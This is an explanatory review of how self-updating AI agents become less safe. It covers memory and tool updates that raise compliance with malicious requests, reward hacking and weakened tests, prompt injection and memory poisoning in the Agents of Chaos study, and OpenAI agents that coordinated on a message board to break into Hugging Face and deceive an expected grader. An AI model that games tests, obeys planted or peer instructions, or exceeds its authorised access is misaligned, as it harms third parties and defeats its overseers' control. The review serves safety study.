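To test memory, they used SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts. Running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, it spent three rounds repairing faults in real software. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with its new strategies in the context. It refused 54.4 per cent of them, down from 99.4 per cent before it had any strategies, and carried out 20.6 per cent, up from 0.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. The strategies did, however, raise its success rate on a sample of 50 software repairs from 46 to 60 per cent.

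In a second experiment, the memory contained misleading feedback. The researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a poor course of action had earned high ratings. The seven models tested did nothing unsafe without the history, but with it they acted against the interests of the user or the company in about 72 per cent of cases on average. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14. When a user reported being shot, Gemini offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, which had pleased earlier patients. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to call an ambulance, and explained that the ratings probably came from people who weren't in danger.

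The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the second experiment measures how models respond to a misleading record but not how often agents would build up such a record in ordinary use.

### Tools and workflow

Shao and colleagues tested the tools that agents write for themselves, using 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could save the tool it wrote for later. In the second task, the archive might contain a file whose name would make a tool that doesn't check names write outside that folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 76 per cent.

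About half of these failures came from a flaw in the saved tool, and the rest came from the agent using a sound tool without necessary checks. These figures don't measure how much harm saving tools caused, since a model that wrote a flawed tool once might write it again from scratch. In a clearer case of harm from reuse, an agent had a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records, leaving in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

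The workflow test used AFlow, which automatically searches for better ways to organise an agent's work. The initial workflow was a single step that wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of improvement on short programming problems, the best workflow wrote three answers and then chose among them. Accuracy rose from 81.6 to 93.3 per cent on one set of problems, but refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The share of those requests that the agent carried out rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

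No step in this workflow looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues found that the final step sometimes picked the most detailed answer even when it was the most harmful. A rough calculation suggests another reason. If each attempt has an independent 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the final step prefers any answer to a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048.$$

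That is close to the measured 5.6 per cent. Attempts at the same request aren't fully independent, so this can't be the full explanation, but it shows how a system can become much less cautious without any change to the model inside it.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

An agent can also retrain its own model. In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them through reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues tested such models on harmful requests every 10 steps during 200 steps of training, and found a gradual but persistent decline in safety, although the problems and solutions contained nothing harmful. When they trained a model to imitate the correct solutions, its responses were safe 52.25 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent after Absolute Zero. Reinforcement learning alone therefore can't explain the decline.

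SEAgent, which trains itself to operate computer programs, also became less cautious as it became more skilled. Its success rate in one code editor rose from 13 to 40.5 per cent. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that SEAgent's rate of unsafe completions on a safety test rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. Shao and colleagues observed that it stopped avoiding phishing websites.

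Memory can fail much more abruptly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the researchers checked an agent's behaviour every 10 rounds. The behaviour was stable until round 60, when the agent's safety collapsed. During the previous ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

Regular tests can reveal a gradual decline before it goes far, but an agent can pass one test, learn a bad rule the next day and apply it to every customer until the next test. However, someone who finds the rule can simply delete it. The evidence for the collapse is thin because it comes from one simulated history with ten test questions per check.

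### How well the remedies worked

The researchers tried simple remedies. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experience as a reference and decide for itself. For workflow, they added an instruction to avoid harmful answers in the step that chooses among them. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Component and measure | Before updating | After updating | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
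| Memory: malicious requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory with misleading ratings: unsafe actions | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Workflow: malicious requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

In each row, the remedy recovered roughly a quarter of what the agent had lost. The memory instruction did not measurably reduce performance, since SE-Agent still completed 60 per cent of its repairs.

For agents that train themselves, a short course of extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent. The largest improvement came with tools from the internet. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised the best model's refusal rate for projects with hidden malicious code from 7.28 to 69 per cent. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues recommend a scan before saving and a second check before reuse, but they tested neither.

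*MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful changes in memory, also found that fixed safety instructions were not enough when the agent's memory kept accumulating biased feedback.

### Is it only a longer context?

An agent with memory reads more text before it acts, and models often perform worse with longer contexts. Shao and colleagues compared agents with and without memory, but this comparison can't separate the effect of context length from the effect of what the memory contains.

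Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control for prompt length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected experience only from harmless web and household tasks, and their model weights never changed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests, along with either this experience or standing instructions lengthened to take up the same space. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests that the agents carried out.

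| Model | No experience | With experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |

The content of the experience made a difference, but length made almost none. The household tests gave a similar result, although GPT-4o's rate there rose slightly with the longer instructions. The agents also became less safe as they retrieved more experience at once.

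This is probably because a record of completed tasks contains many examples of how to proceed and hardly any of when to stop. The control doesn't show whether it matters that the agent collected the experience itself. A manual of worked examples written by a person might have the same effect, in which case self-modification would be just one way to create the problem.

Part of the decline also comes from increased competence. Zhao and colleagues inspected the cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the experience had merely taught the agent to format its commands properly, and the agent had been safe before only because it couldn't complete the task. This explained 39 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cases in the household tests, but only 9 per cent in the web tests.

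In a further experiment, researchers also gave agents harmful tasks as they learned, and controlled whether the agents' memories recorded refusals, completed harmful tasks or both. Recorded refusals kept unsafe behaviour down, even when mixed with completed harmful tasks. But they also made the agents less successful at legitimate tasks, apparently because the agents refused too often.

### Newer models

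Better models have not removed the problem. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants based on GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. Each assistant had access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. It carried out five ordinary tasks and could update either its instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then switched off updates and gave the same five safety tests to the assistant and to an agent that had never updated itself.

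The updated agents completed 47.2 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the unchanged agents. They also failed the safety requirements in 316 of 720 tests, while the unchanged agents failed in none. That contrast exaggerates the effect of updating, because the researchers searched for tests that the updated agent would fail and the unchanged one would pass. Across all the versions of the tests they tried, the updated agents failed 32 per cent of the time and the unchanged ones 24 per cent, an increase of about a third. Those versions also came from the search for failures, so the effect in everyday use could be smaller.

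Updates to tools caused failures most often, in 56 per cent of tests, compared with 39 per cent for instructions and 37 per cent for memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Using the tool in a later task without making that request could expose them.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied six of the strongest recent models, including Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. In one experiment, agents made notes while correctly updating some outdated software tests. With those notes in memory, they later weakened correct tests that had caught broken safeguards. The notes also led to more cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and the increase was larger for the stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models. In another experiment, notes from conversations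 in which users wanted emotional support made the models judge mathematical work, arguments and poems too generously.

This suggests that more capable models may not automatically use their memories well. They may be better at finding lessons in their notes, including ones that don't apply.

But *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that one frontier model was more sceptical of its own memory. The researchers tested agents on tasks that required facts from earlier sessions, such as a refund amount that the user had since changed. The frontier model remembered the new amount but sometimes asked for a supervisor's approval instead of acting on it, because the record "traces back only to my own confirmation messages". It completed 75 per cent of the tasks, while weaker models completed them all, so a test of task success alone would have ranked it last. An update process that selected for task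 success would probably remove this caution.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites more of itself than any of these agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's original design required with tests of programming ability. The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. Each round of improvement has four steps:

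1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a programming test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

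The language model inside the agent never changes, and the agents can't alter the rules for choosing parents or running the archive. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a standard test of software repair, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

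Two comparisons suggest that self-modification contributed to the system's progress. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements could not help produce further improvements, and progress soon levelled off. In the other, the system always built on its latest version and did worse, because one bad change held back everything after it. The line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

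The gains carried over to another model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the original agent solved 19 per cent of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The evolved agent's improvements were ordinary engineering, such as more precise file editing and making several attempts at a problem before picking the best.

Sakana AI, which developed the Darwin Gödel Machine with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, reports that the system sometimes raised its score by defeating the purpose of a measurement. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents it produced. But the system selected agents for their programming scores, and the paper reports no test comparing their willingness to carry out harmful requests before and after self-modification. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark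 leaves out safety, self-modification could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

Similar problems are common in newer code-improving agents. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* gave agents public tests to improve against and hid a second set. The public scores rose without a matching real improvement in 73.8 per cent of attempts to speed up code for graphics chips, and in 46.8 per cent of attempts to improve algorithms. A hidden test can catch false gains in speed, and the same method could work for caution if developers measured it.

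### When updating makes agents safer

If caution decays because nobody selects for it, adding it to the selection test should help. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, did this with two small models of about 4 billion parameters. Their system collects an agent's failures, proposes a change to one part of its safety instructions or its library of written skills, and tests the old and new versions on the same tasks. It keeps the new harness $H'$ in place of the old one $H$ only if

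$$J(H') \ge J(H) + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad G(H', H) = 1,$$

where $J$ is the average score for useful and safe behaviour and $\delta$ is the minimum improvement. $G$ equals 1 only if safety, performance on harmless tasks and the quality of the agent's work have not got worse. A change that makes the agent more productive but less safe therefore fails, however much it raises the average.

With the model's weights unchanged, the evolved skills raised one model's refusals of harmful requests from 29 to 77 per cent, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 83 to 77. The other model's refusals rose only from 7 to 23 per cent, but its score for harmful behaviour more than halved and it did better on harmless tasks. Reinforcement learning without the evolved skills made the first model slightly less likely to refuse, even though the rewards included safety.

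These results show that agents can update themselves without becoming less safe, but these agents had outside help. A separate rule-based checker scored each completed attempt for safety and usefulness, and much stronger models, such as GPT-5.5, proposed the changes. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, it is still an open question whether an agent can stay safe with no human input into its goals, feedback or updates.

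There is also evidence that updating can make agents more reliable if the memory is well managed. Agents with *MemGuard* (2026), which stores the results of checks along with each memory, increasingly outperformed agents without memory as they completed more tasks. They also needed fewer steps, partly because they repeated fewer failed actions. Memory without such controls can make agents less reliable. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model kept rewriting its notes into shorter summaries. The notes helped at first, but after enough rewriting the agent did worse than one with no memory.

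*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) explains how a wrong rule in an agent's summary of its experience can lead to more errors. The rule shapes what the agent does next, and the agent then derives new rules from that behaviour. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a search tool is broken will stop using it, so its later records will contain no successful searches to correct the belief. The paper's remedy is to store only what happened and how it turned out, and to work out fresh guidance for each task. This gave a higher success rate than the other memory designs tested and used the fewest model calls on average. An incorrect record can still mislead the agent, but its mistaken conclusions are no longer stored as evidence for later ones.

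### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun personally attacked a matplotlib maintainer, in what may be a case of harmful self-modification outside the laboratory. The agent ran on OpenClaw and could edit its own identity file, SOUL.md, which OpenClaw agents read at the start of every session. Bau Lab compares this file to a constitution.

The maintainer published the file on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, after the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The file opened by describing the agent as important and "a scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, support free speech, and not "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It prohibited being unpleasant or leaking private information, but allowed everything else. The last line invited the agent to update the file as it learned who it was, and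 another line required it to tell the user about any changes.

The file contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. A combative personality and very little supervision may have been enough to lead the agent to attack someone.

By the operator's account, the project was a kind of social experiment. The agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and write a blog about its work. The operator usually sent it messages of five to ten words, and often told it to answer comments without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said their only response to the first complaints was to tell the agent to "act more professional". The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech entered the file or changed.

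Those two lines are the main reason to suspect self-modification. The agent may have added them after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But the opening line has a grammatical mistake and the line about free speech has a misspelling, which suggests that a person wrote them. Other parts of the file read more like a model's writing. The operator also has a reason to play down their own role.

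The maintainer estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack by itself, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The main evidence for the first explanation is that the agent was publicly active day and night for 59 hours. The Shamblog reports that the attack appeared eight hours into this period. The continuous activity suggests that a program was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it a private message at any time.

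The 75 per cent covers two explanations. The operator may have written a combative file, or the agent may have made the file more combative through its own edits. The maintainer suspects a mixture of both. The public evidence isn't enough to tell, because nobody has published the file's earlier versions or the operator's complete messages, and the anonymous operator could have invented the file. Even a full edit history would show only who wrote the disputed lines, not whether they caused the attack. To test that, someone would have to rerun the agent many times with and without those lines, rejecting its code each time. They would also need to know which model wrote the post, because the operator had switched between models from several companies.

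## Does autonomy make manipulation more harmful?

It is unclear who wrote the combative lines in MJ Rathbun's identity file, but an attacker could plant such lines. Anyone whose words reach an agent may be able to influence what it does. Autonomy, planning and memory all affect how much damage that influence can cause.

### Why text can steer an agent

An agent's instructions share one context with every email or web page it has opened. The software running the agent labels each part, and developers train models to give some labels more weight than others, but nothing guarantees that a model will do so. Language models have no equivalent to the safeguard in database software, which lets a programmer send a command and a customer's name separately so that the name is never run as a command.

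*Not What You've Signed Up For*, a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, introduced "indirect" prompt injection, which lets an attacker target software built around a model without interacting with the model directly. The threats it listed included data theft and injections that spread from one system to another.

*Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, calls prompt injection a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. An OpenClaw agent's files name its owner, but the agent has no sure way to check whether the person writing to it is that owner, so nobody can guarantee that it will ignore a planted instruction. That doesn't mean most attempts succeed, and the agents in the study refused many of them.

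### What each property adds

In a hypothetical example, a company's office agent reads an email from a fraudster posing as a supplier. The email gives the fraudster's bank account as the supplier's new account for future payments.

If the agent can only summarise emails, the worst it can do is repeat the false account number, and an employee still has to make the payment. An autonomous agent that receives the same planted email makes the payment itself, so nobody gets a chance to question the email before the money leaves.

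As the agent carries out its plan, it uses the false number in later steps that don't refer to the email. It updates the supplier's record and schedules the next three payments. When the real supplier complains about an unpaid invoice, the agent replies that the company has already paid. An employee who checked that reply would find that the company's records support it.

If the agent also has long-term memory, it could save a note about the new account. The company might discover the fraud a week later and delete the email, but the note would still be there. Planting false or harmful material in an agent's memory is called memory poisoning.

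Memory also gives a planted instruction more chances to work. Suppose an instruction has a 2 per cent chance of working each time an agent reads it. If the agent saves the instruction to a file that it reads at the start of every session, the chance that it works at least once in 100 sessions is about 87 per cent, assuming the readings are independent.

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who makes 100 separate attempts, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. A 2 per cent success rate per attempt may describe the risk from a stray web page well, but it badly understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

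But real attempts aren't independent. A model that rejects a message for a stable reason will probably reject it the hundredth time too, so an attacker gains more by changing the approach than by repeating it. In *Agents of Chaos*, several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before one succeeded. Other attacks need less persistence. The paper cites experiments by Zhang et al. (2025) in which prompt injection trapped agents in endless loops more than 80 per cent of the time.

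### Six agents and twenty researchers

For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine and memory files it could edit, and it could use email and the chat service Discord. The paper describes eleven main cases, most of them failures by the agents, and five others in which an attack did not go as the researchers expected.

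The agents usually obeyed people who were not their owners if the request didn't look harmful. They listed and moved files for a researcher who gave no clear reason. Another researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent details of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and later sent the full text of nine.

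The wording of requests made a large difference. An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number from its owner's email. When the same researcher asked for the emails themselves, Jarvis sent them, including the Social Security number and a bank account number.

Some requests had effects that lasted much longer than the conversation. One researcher asked two agents to reply to each other's messages, and they kept doing so for at least nine days. Another researcher asked the agent Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested wiping its whole mail setup, and did so once she agreed. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox. Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software.

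Impersonation did the most direct damage. When a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed that the underlying account was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicion, so it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete the files holding its memory and personality. Better memory would have protected Ash in this case.

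### Changes made under pressure

Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of them complained and rejected each of Ash's remedies as inadequate. Ash first offered to remove his name, then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory, and finally agreed to leave the server. It said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but kept replying whenever someone new wrote to it.

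The pressure had limits. Ash refused to delete its entire memory file, even when another agent argued for it. Ash immediately agreed to stay on the server when its owner said the server was Ash's own. The paper suggests that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made Ash easier to exploit. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it, and Ash really had done something wrong.

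The clearest case of memory poisoning involved no pressure. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and later added harmful rules. Ash followed them, trying to persuade other agents to shut down, removing people from the server and sending emails without permission. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

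Checking Ash's memory when it saved the link would have revealed nothing harmful, because the rules came later. However, Ash followed them only after the researcher reminded it to look at the document. The case therefore shows how memory can keep a channel open for an attacker, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent would have done on its own.

### When the agents resisted

The agents were better at recognising obvious attacks than at questioning ordinary-looking requests. One agent rejected instructions hidden in coded text and in an image, as well as false claims that someone had switched off its safety settings. It refused more than 14 variations of one such trick. Another refused to forge the sender of an email, even after several assurances that this was a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to alter private emails, although it had revealed them.

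Some of this resistance was weaker than it looked. A researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by messaging the supposedly stolen Discord account to ask whether its user was the real owner. An impostor would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further evidence.

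Communication between agents also helped them resist manipulation. An agent called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while a second agent, Mira, complied. When they discussed it, Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to explore their systems, and Mira decided to stop granting such requests. However, Ash had spread a harmful document through similar communication.

### What the cases can show

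*Agents of Chaos* claims only that the attacks are possible, which a single success is enough to prove. It gives no failure rates. The researchers chose their own methods, changed them as they went, and did not record every failed attempt. They also made different requests of different agents, so the cases can't show whether Claude or Kimi was easier to manipulate.

The study shows that manipulating agents that have memory and can act without approval for each action can cause real and lasting damage. It doesn't show whether these abilities amplify the harm or how much each contributes, because nobody tried the same manipulation on an agent without memory or one that needed approval for each action. In practice, people started most of the agents' actions.

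### Agents that steered one another

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 influenced one another without any outside attacker. They were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, but they found a way to exchange messages.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed records of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' written reasoning.

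The agents had started leaving one another messages during training. According to OpenAI, on 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on a shared server, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. In early July, the agents' activity caused the server to fail, and OpenAI's repairs also removed the messages. The people in charge of the response did not realise how important the messages were, and testing resumed on 7 July.

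After the messages were removed, the next group of agents was exchanging messages again within about a day. OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication in rare cases, probably because the company also trains models to work together through an approved tool.

| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | An agent starts the main message board. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
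| 9 | The agent hands over its notes to another with the same task and a much larger computing budget |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face logins on the public internet and posts them on the board |
| 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others join the attack |
| 12 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |
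| 19–20 | OpenAI detects agents in its own systems and connects them to the attack |

Wijk and colleagues estimate that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

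Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a "sprawling hierarchy". The agent that inherited the notes on 9 July became an important coordinator, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. But the agents were far from disciplined. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead.

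The board served as shared memory because posts remained after the agents that wrote them had stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents, and OpenAI reports that they used it to regain control of the shared server.

### Impossible tasks and a shared mistake

ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret as proof. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of these tasks are impossible, so an agent given one of them can't succeed honestly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the agents concluded that some tasks might be impossible, which seems to have pushed them towards cheating.

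The agent that started the board had one of these tasks. After hours of work, it concluded that the flaw it was supposed to use could never reveal the secret, and it asked other agents for ideas. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the secret for any task.

The agents could have submitted these secrets and received full marks, but they didn't know that. Some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would study each agent's record and reject a secret obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how that grader worked. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

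The board amplified an honest mistake. An isolated agent with the same false belief might also have wasted its time or tried to cheat, but on the board the belief spread from agent to agent and became the basis for projects involving hundreds of them. The first agent even included it in its handover notes, so the new coordinator started with the same misunderstanding.

### How a "GO" overrode an agent's doubts

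OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and that its instructions covered only the test's own target, so it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

The message contained no new evidence about whether the attack was allowed, and its sender had no more authority than the agent that received it. The deadline also left little time to reconsider. The agent behaved much like Ash, which gave private emails to a stranger who said time was running out.

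Training may explain some of this deference. OpenAI had taught the model to divide work with other agents, and in that setting, following another agent's request is usually correct. The agents had also developed their own rules for shared work, where "HOLD" meant wait and "GO" meant continue. The agent may have mistaken a signal about timing for permission to attack.

Agents on the board could not be sure who had sent a message. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which let others check whether two messages came from the same sender. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature would also prove only which agent had sent a "GO", and other agents would still need to check whether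 it had the right to give one.

### Pressure to give up a task

Some agents ran experiments to learn more about the grader, even though this was likely to ruin their own tasks. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find volunteers, usually among agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets.

One volunteer still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, but it eventually agreed to sacrifice its task after other agents told it to. Another volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. A recruiter argued that the volunteer had nothing left to lose, that the results would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The volunteer seems to have given in.

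The recruiter's first argument relied on the shared mistake about the grader. Agents that had seen the calculated secret could have submitted it and passed, but many thought that seeing it meant they could no longer pass, so they seemed to have little to lose by sacrificing their tasks.

Not every agent put the group first. The agent that had proposed a series of risky experiments prepared to run one itself, but cancelled it after deciding that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit.

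### The agents that declined

Some agents refused to join the attack. OpenAI quotes one that read about the break-in and called it "clearly unethical". Another recognised the activity as coordinated hacking. A few tried to stop other agents from transferring private data.

Messages from other agents could also prevent harm. One agent had gained access to an email account by breaking into another system. It wanted to use the account to ask the owner of a private dataset for access, and it asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the plan.

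Such restraint was rare. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined it. The others, about 50 at most, didn't necessarily object, since some may have been busy with other work. Many agents that joined had written that the attack was outside their task or ethically doubtful. Three to six agents considered alerting a person, but none tried.

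### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI says that agents' attempts to look up solutions were a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were looking for information about the grader more than for answers. The researchers used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and each agent could give several reasons.

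| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Logins or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

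Most agents gave both of the first two reasons, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. When the AI model had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose the grader for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. According to OpenAI's summary, most agents already had the secret they needed and kept going because they thought it wasn't enough. This fits the outside investigators' explanation better than it fits a simple search for answers.

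OpenAI presents the refusals as evidence that some ethical limits could survive in the group, while Wijk and colleagues emphasise how rarely ethical concerns changed what agents did. Both claims can be true, but the second better describes how most agents behaved.

Each account has weaknesses. OpenAI was investigating its own failure, although it had much wider access and could look for causes in the model's training. The outside investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their remit did not cover causes in training. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they did not have time to check the classifications behind the table in detail.

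### Manipulation or shared incentives?

If shared incentives were the whole explanation, agents with the same model and the same kind of impossible task should have made similar choices even without persuasion. Some evidence supports this prediction. On 13 May, before the first message board had formed, an agent in training guessed that a missing file came from Hugging Face and used someone else's exposed login to search for it. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* also notes that the models were already prone to reward hacking when they found the board.

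The reasons in the table also point mainly to shared incentives. Nearly every agent wanted information about the grader, while only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. But the table probably understates the influence of other agents, because an agent can adopt a goal from others and then describe it as its own. Many of the agents that joined on 11 July had learned from the board that the attack was possible, and the false belief about the grader also circulated there.

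Shared incentives explain the sacrifices less well, because a sacrifice helped the group but hurt the agent's own score. An agent that believed its score was already lost had little reason to refuse, but the agent with a large budget hesitated until others pressed it. The "GO" is also hard to explain by incentives alone, since the agent already wanted to continue and had stopped because of its doubts. One agent gave both explanations when it decided to continue an attack it knew was out of bounds: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

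The best explanation seems to be that impossible tasks and training gave the agents a reason to cheat, and the board gave them a way to do it together. Most of their posts there were sincere. Roughly 37,000 messages shared information or ideas, and about 3,800 coordinated work. There are a few documented cases of manipulation in the ordinary sense, where one agent pressures another into something it would otherwise refuse. Neither account includes an estimate of how common this was.

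Autonomy made that influence more dangerous, whether or not it counts as manipulation. These agents could respond to a two-letter message by acting against a real company within minutes, without any person seeing the message first.

The records can't show how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without the board, because OpenAI selected almost all of the records by searching for agents that had used the board. A fair comparison would give the same tasks to agents that could not communicate. To test the effect of the "GO" message, researchers could rerun that agent from the moment it paused, with and without the message, as Anthropic did with its own models after its security incidents. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to the main model involved.

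## Can approvals, permissions and undoing contain the damage?

The OpenAI agent that took "GO" as authorisation could act without a person's approval and could reach a real company's servers from a test environment. Either requiring approval or blocking that access would probably have stopped the action. Operators have several such safeguards. Each counters a different way that errors and manipulation are amplified, and they fail in different ways.

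| Remedy | What it interrupts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before costly actions | An error on its way to doing harm | The reviewer approves without looking |
| Narrow permissions | The spread of an error to more systems | The agent finds a route that nobody closed |
| Reversible actions | Harm that continues after someone finds the error | Nobody can take back a payment or a leaked password |
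| Fresh context | Early mistakes that shape later steps | The mistake is still in a file or in memory |
| Versioned and reviewed self-edits | Errors that outlast the session | A harmful entry looks harmless |
| Permission to stop | The search for a forbidden route when a task is impossible | The agent gives up too early |

### How often to check

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step and builds all its later work on the error until somebody reviews it. The reviewer catches everything and restores the last good version. If reviews come every $k$ steps, the expected number of steps the agent takes after an error, in each stretch of $k$, is

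$$k - \frac{1-0.99^k}{0.01}.$$

The fraction is the average number of steps up to and including the first error, counting the whole stretch when there is no error. With a review every 10 steps, the agent wastes 0.44 steps per stretch, or 4.4 per 100 steps, compared with 36.6 per 100 when the reviews are 100 steps apart.

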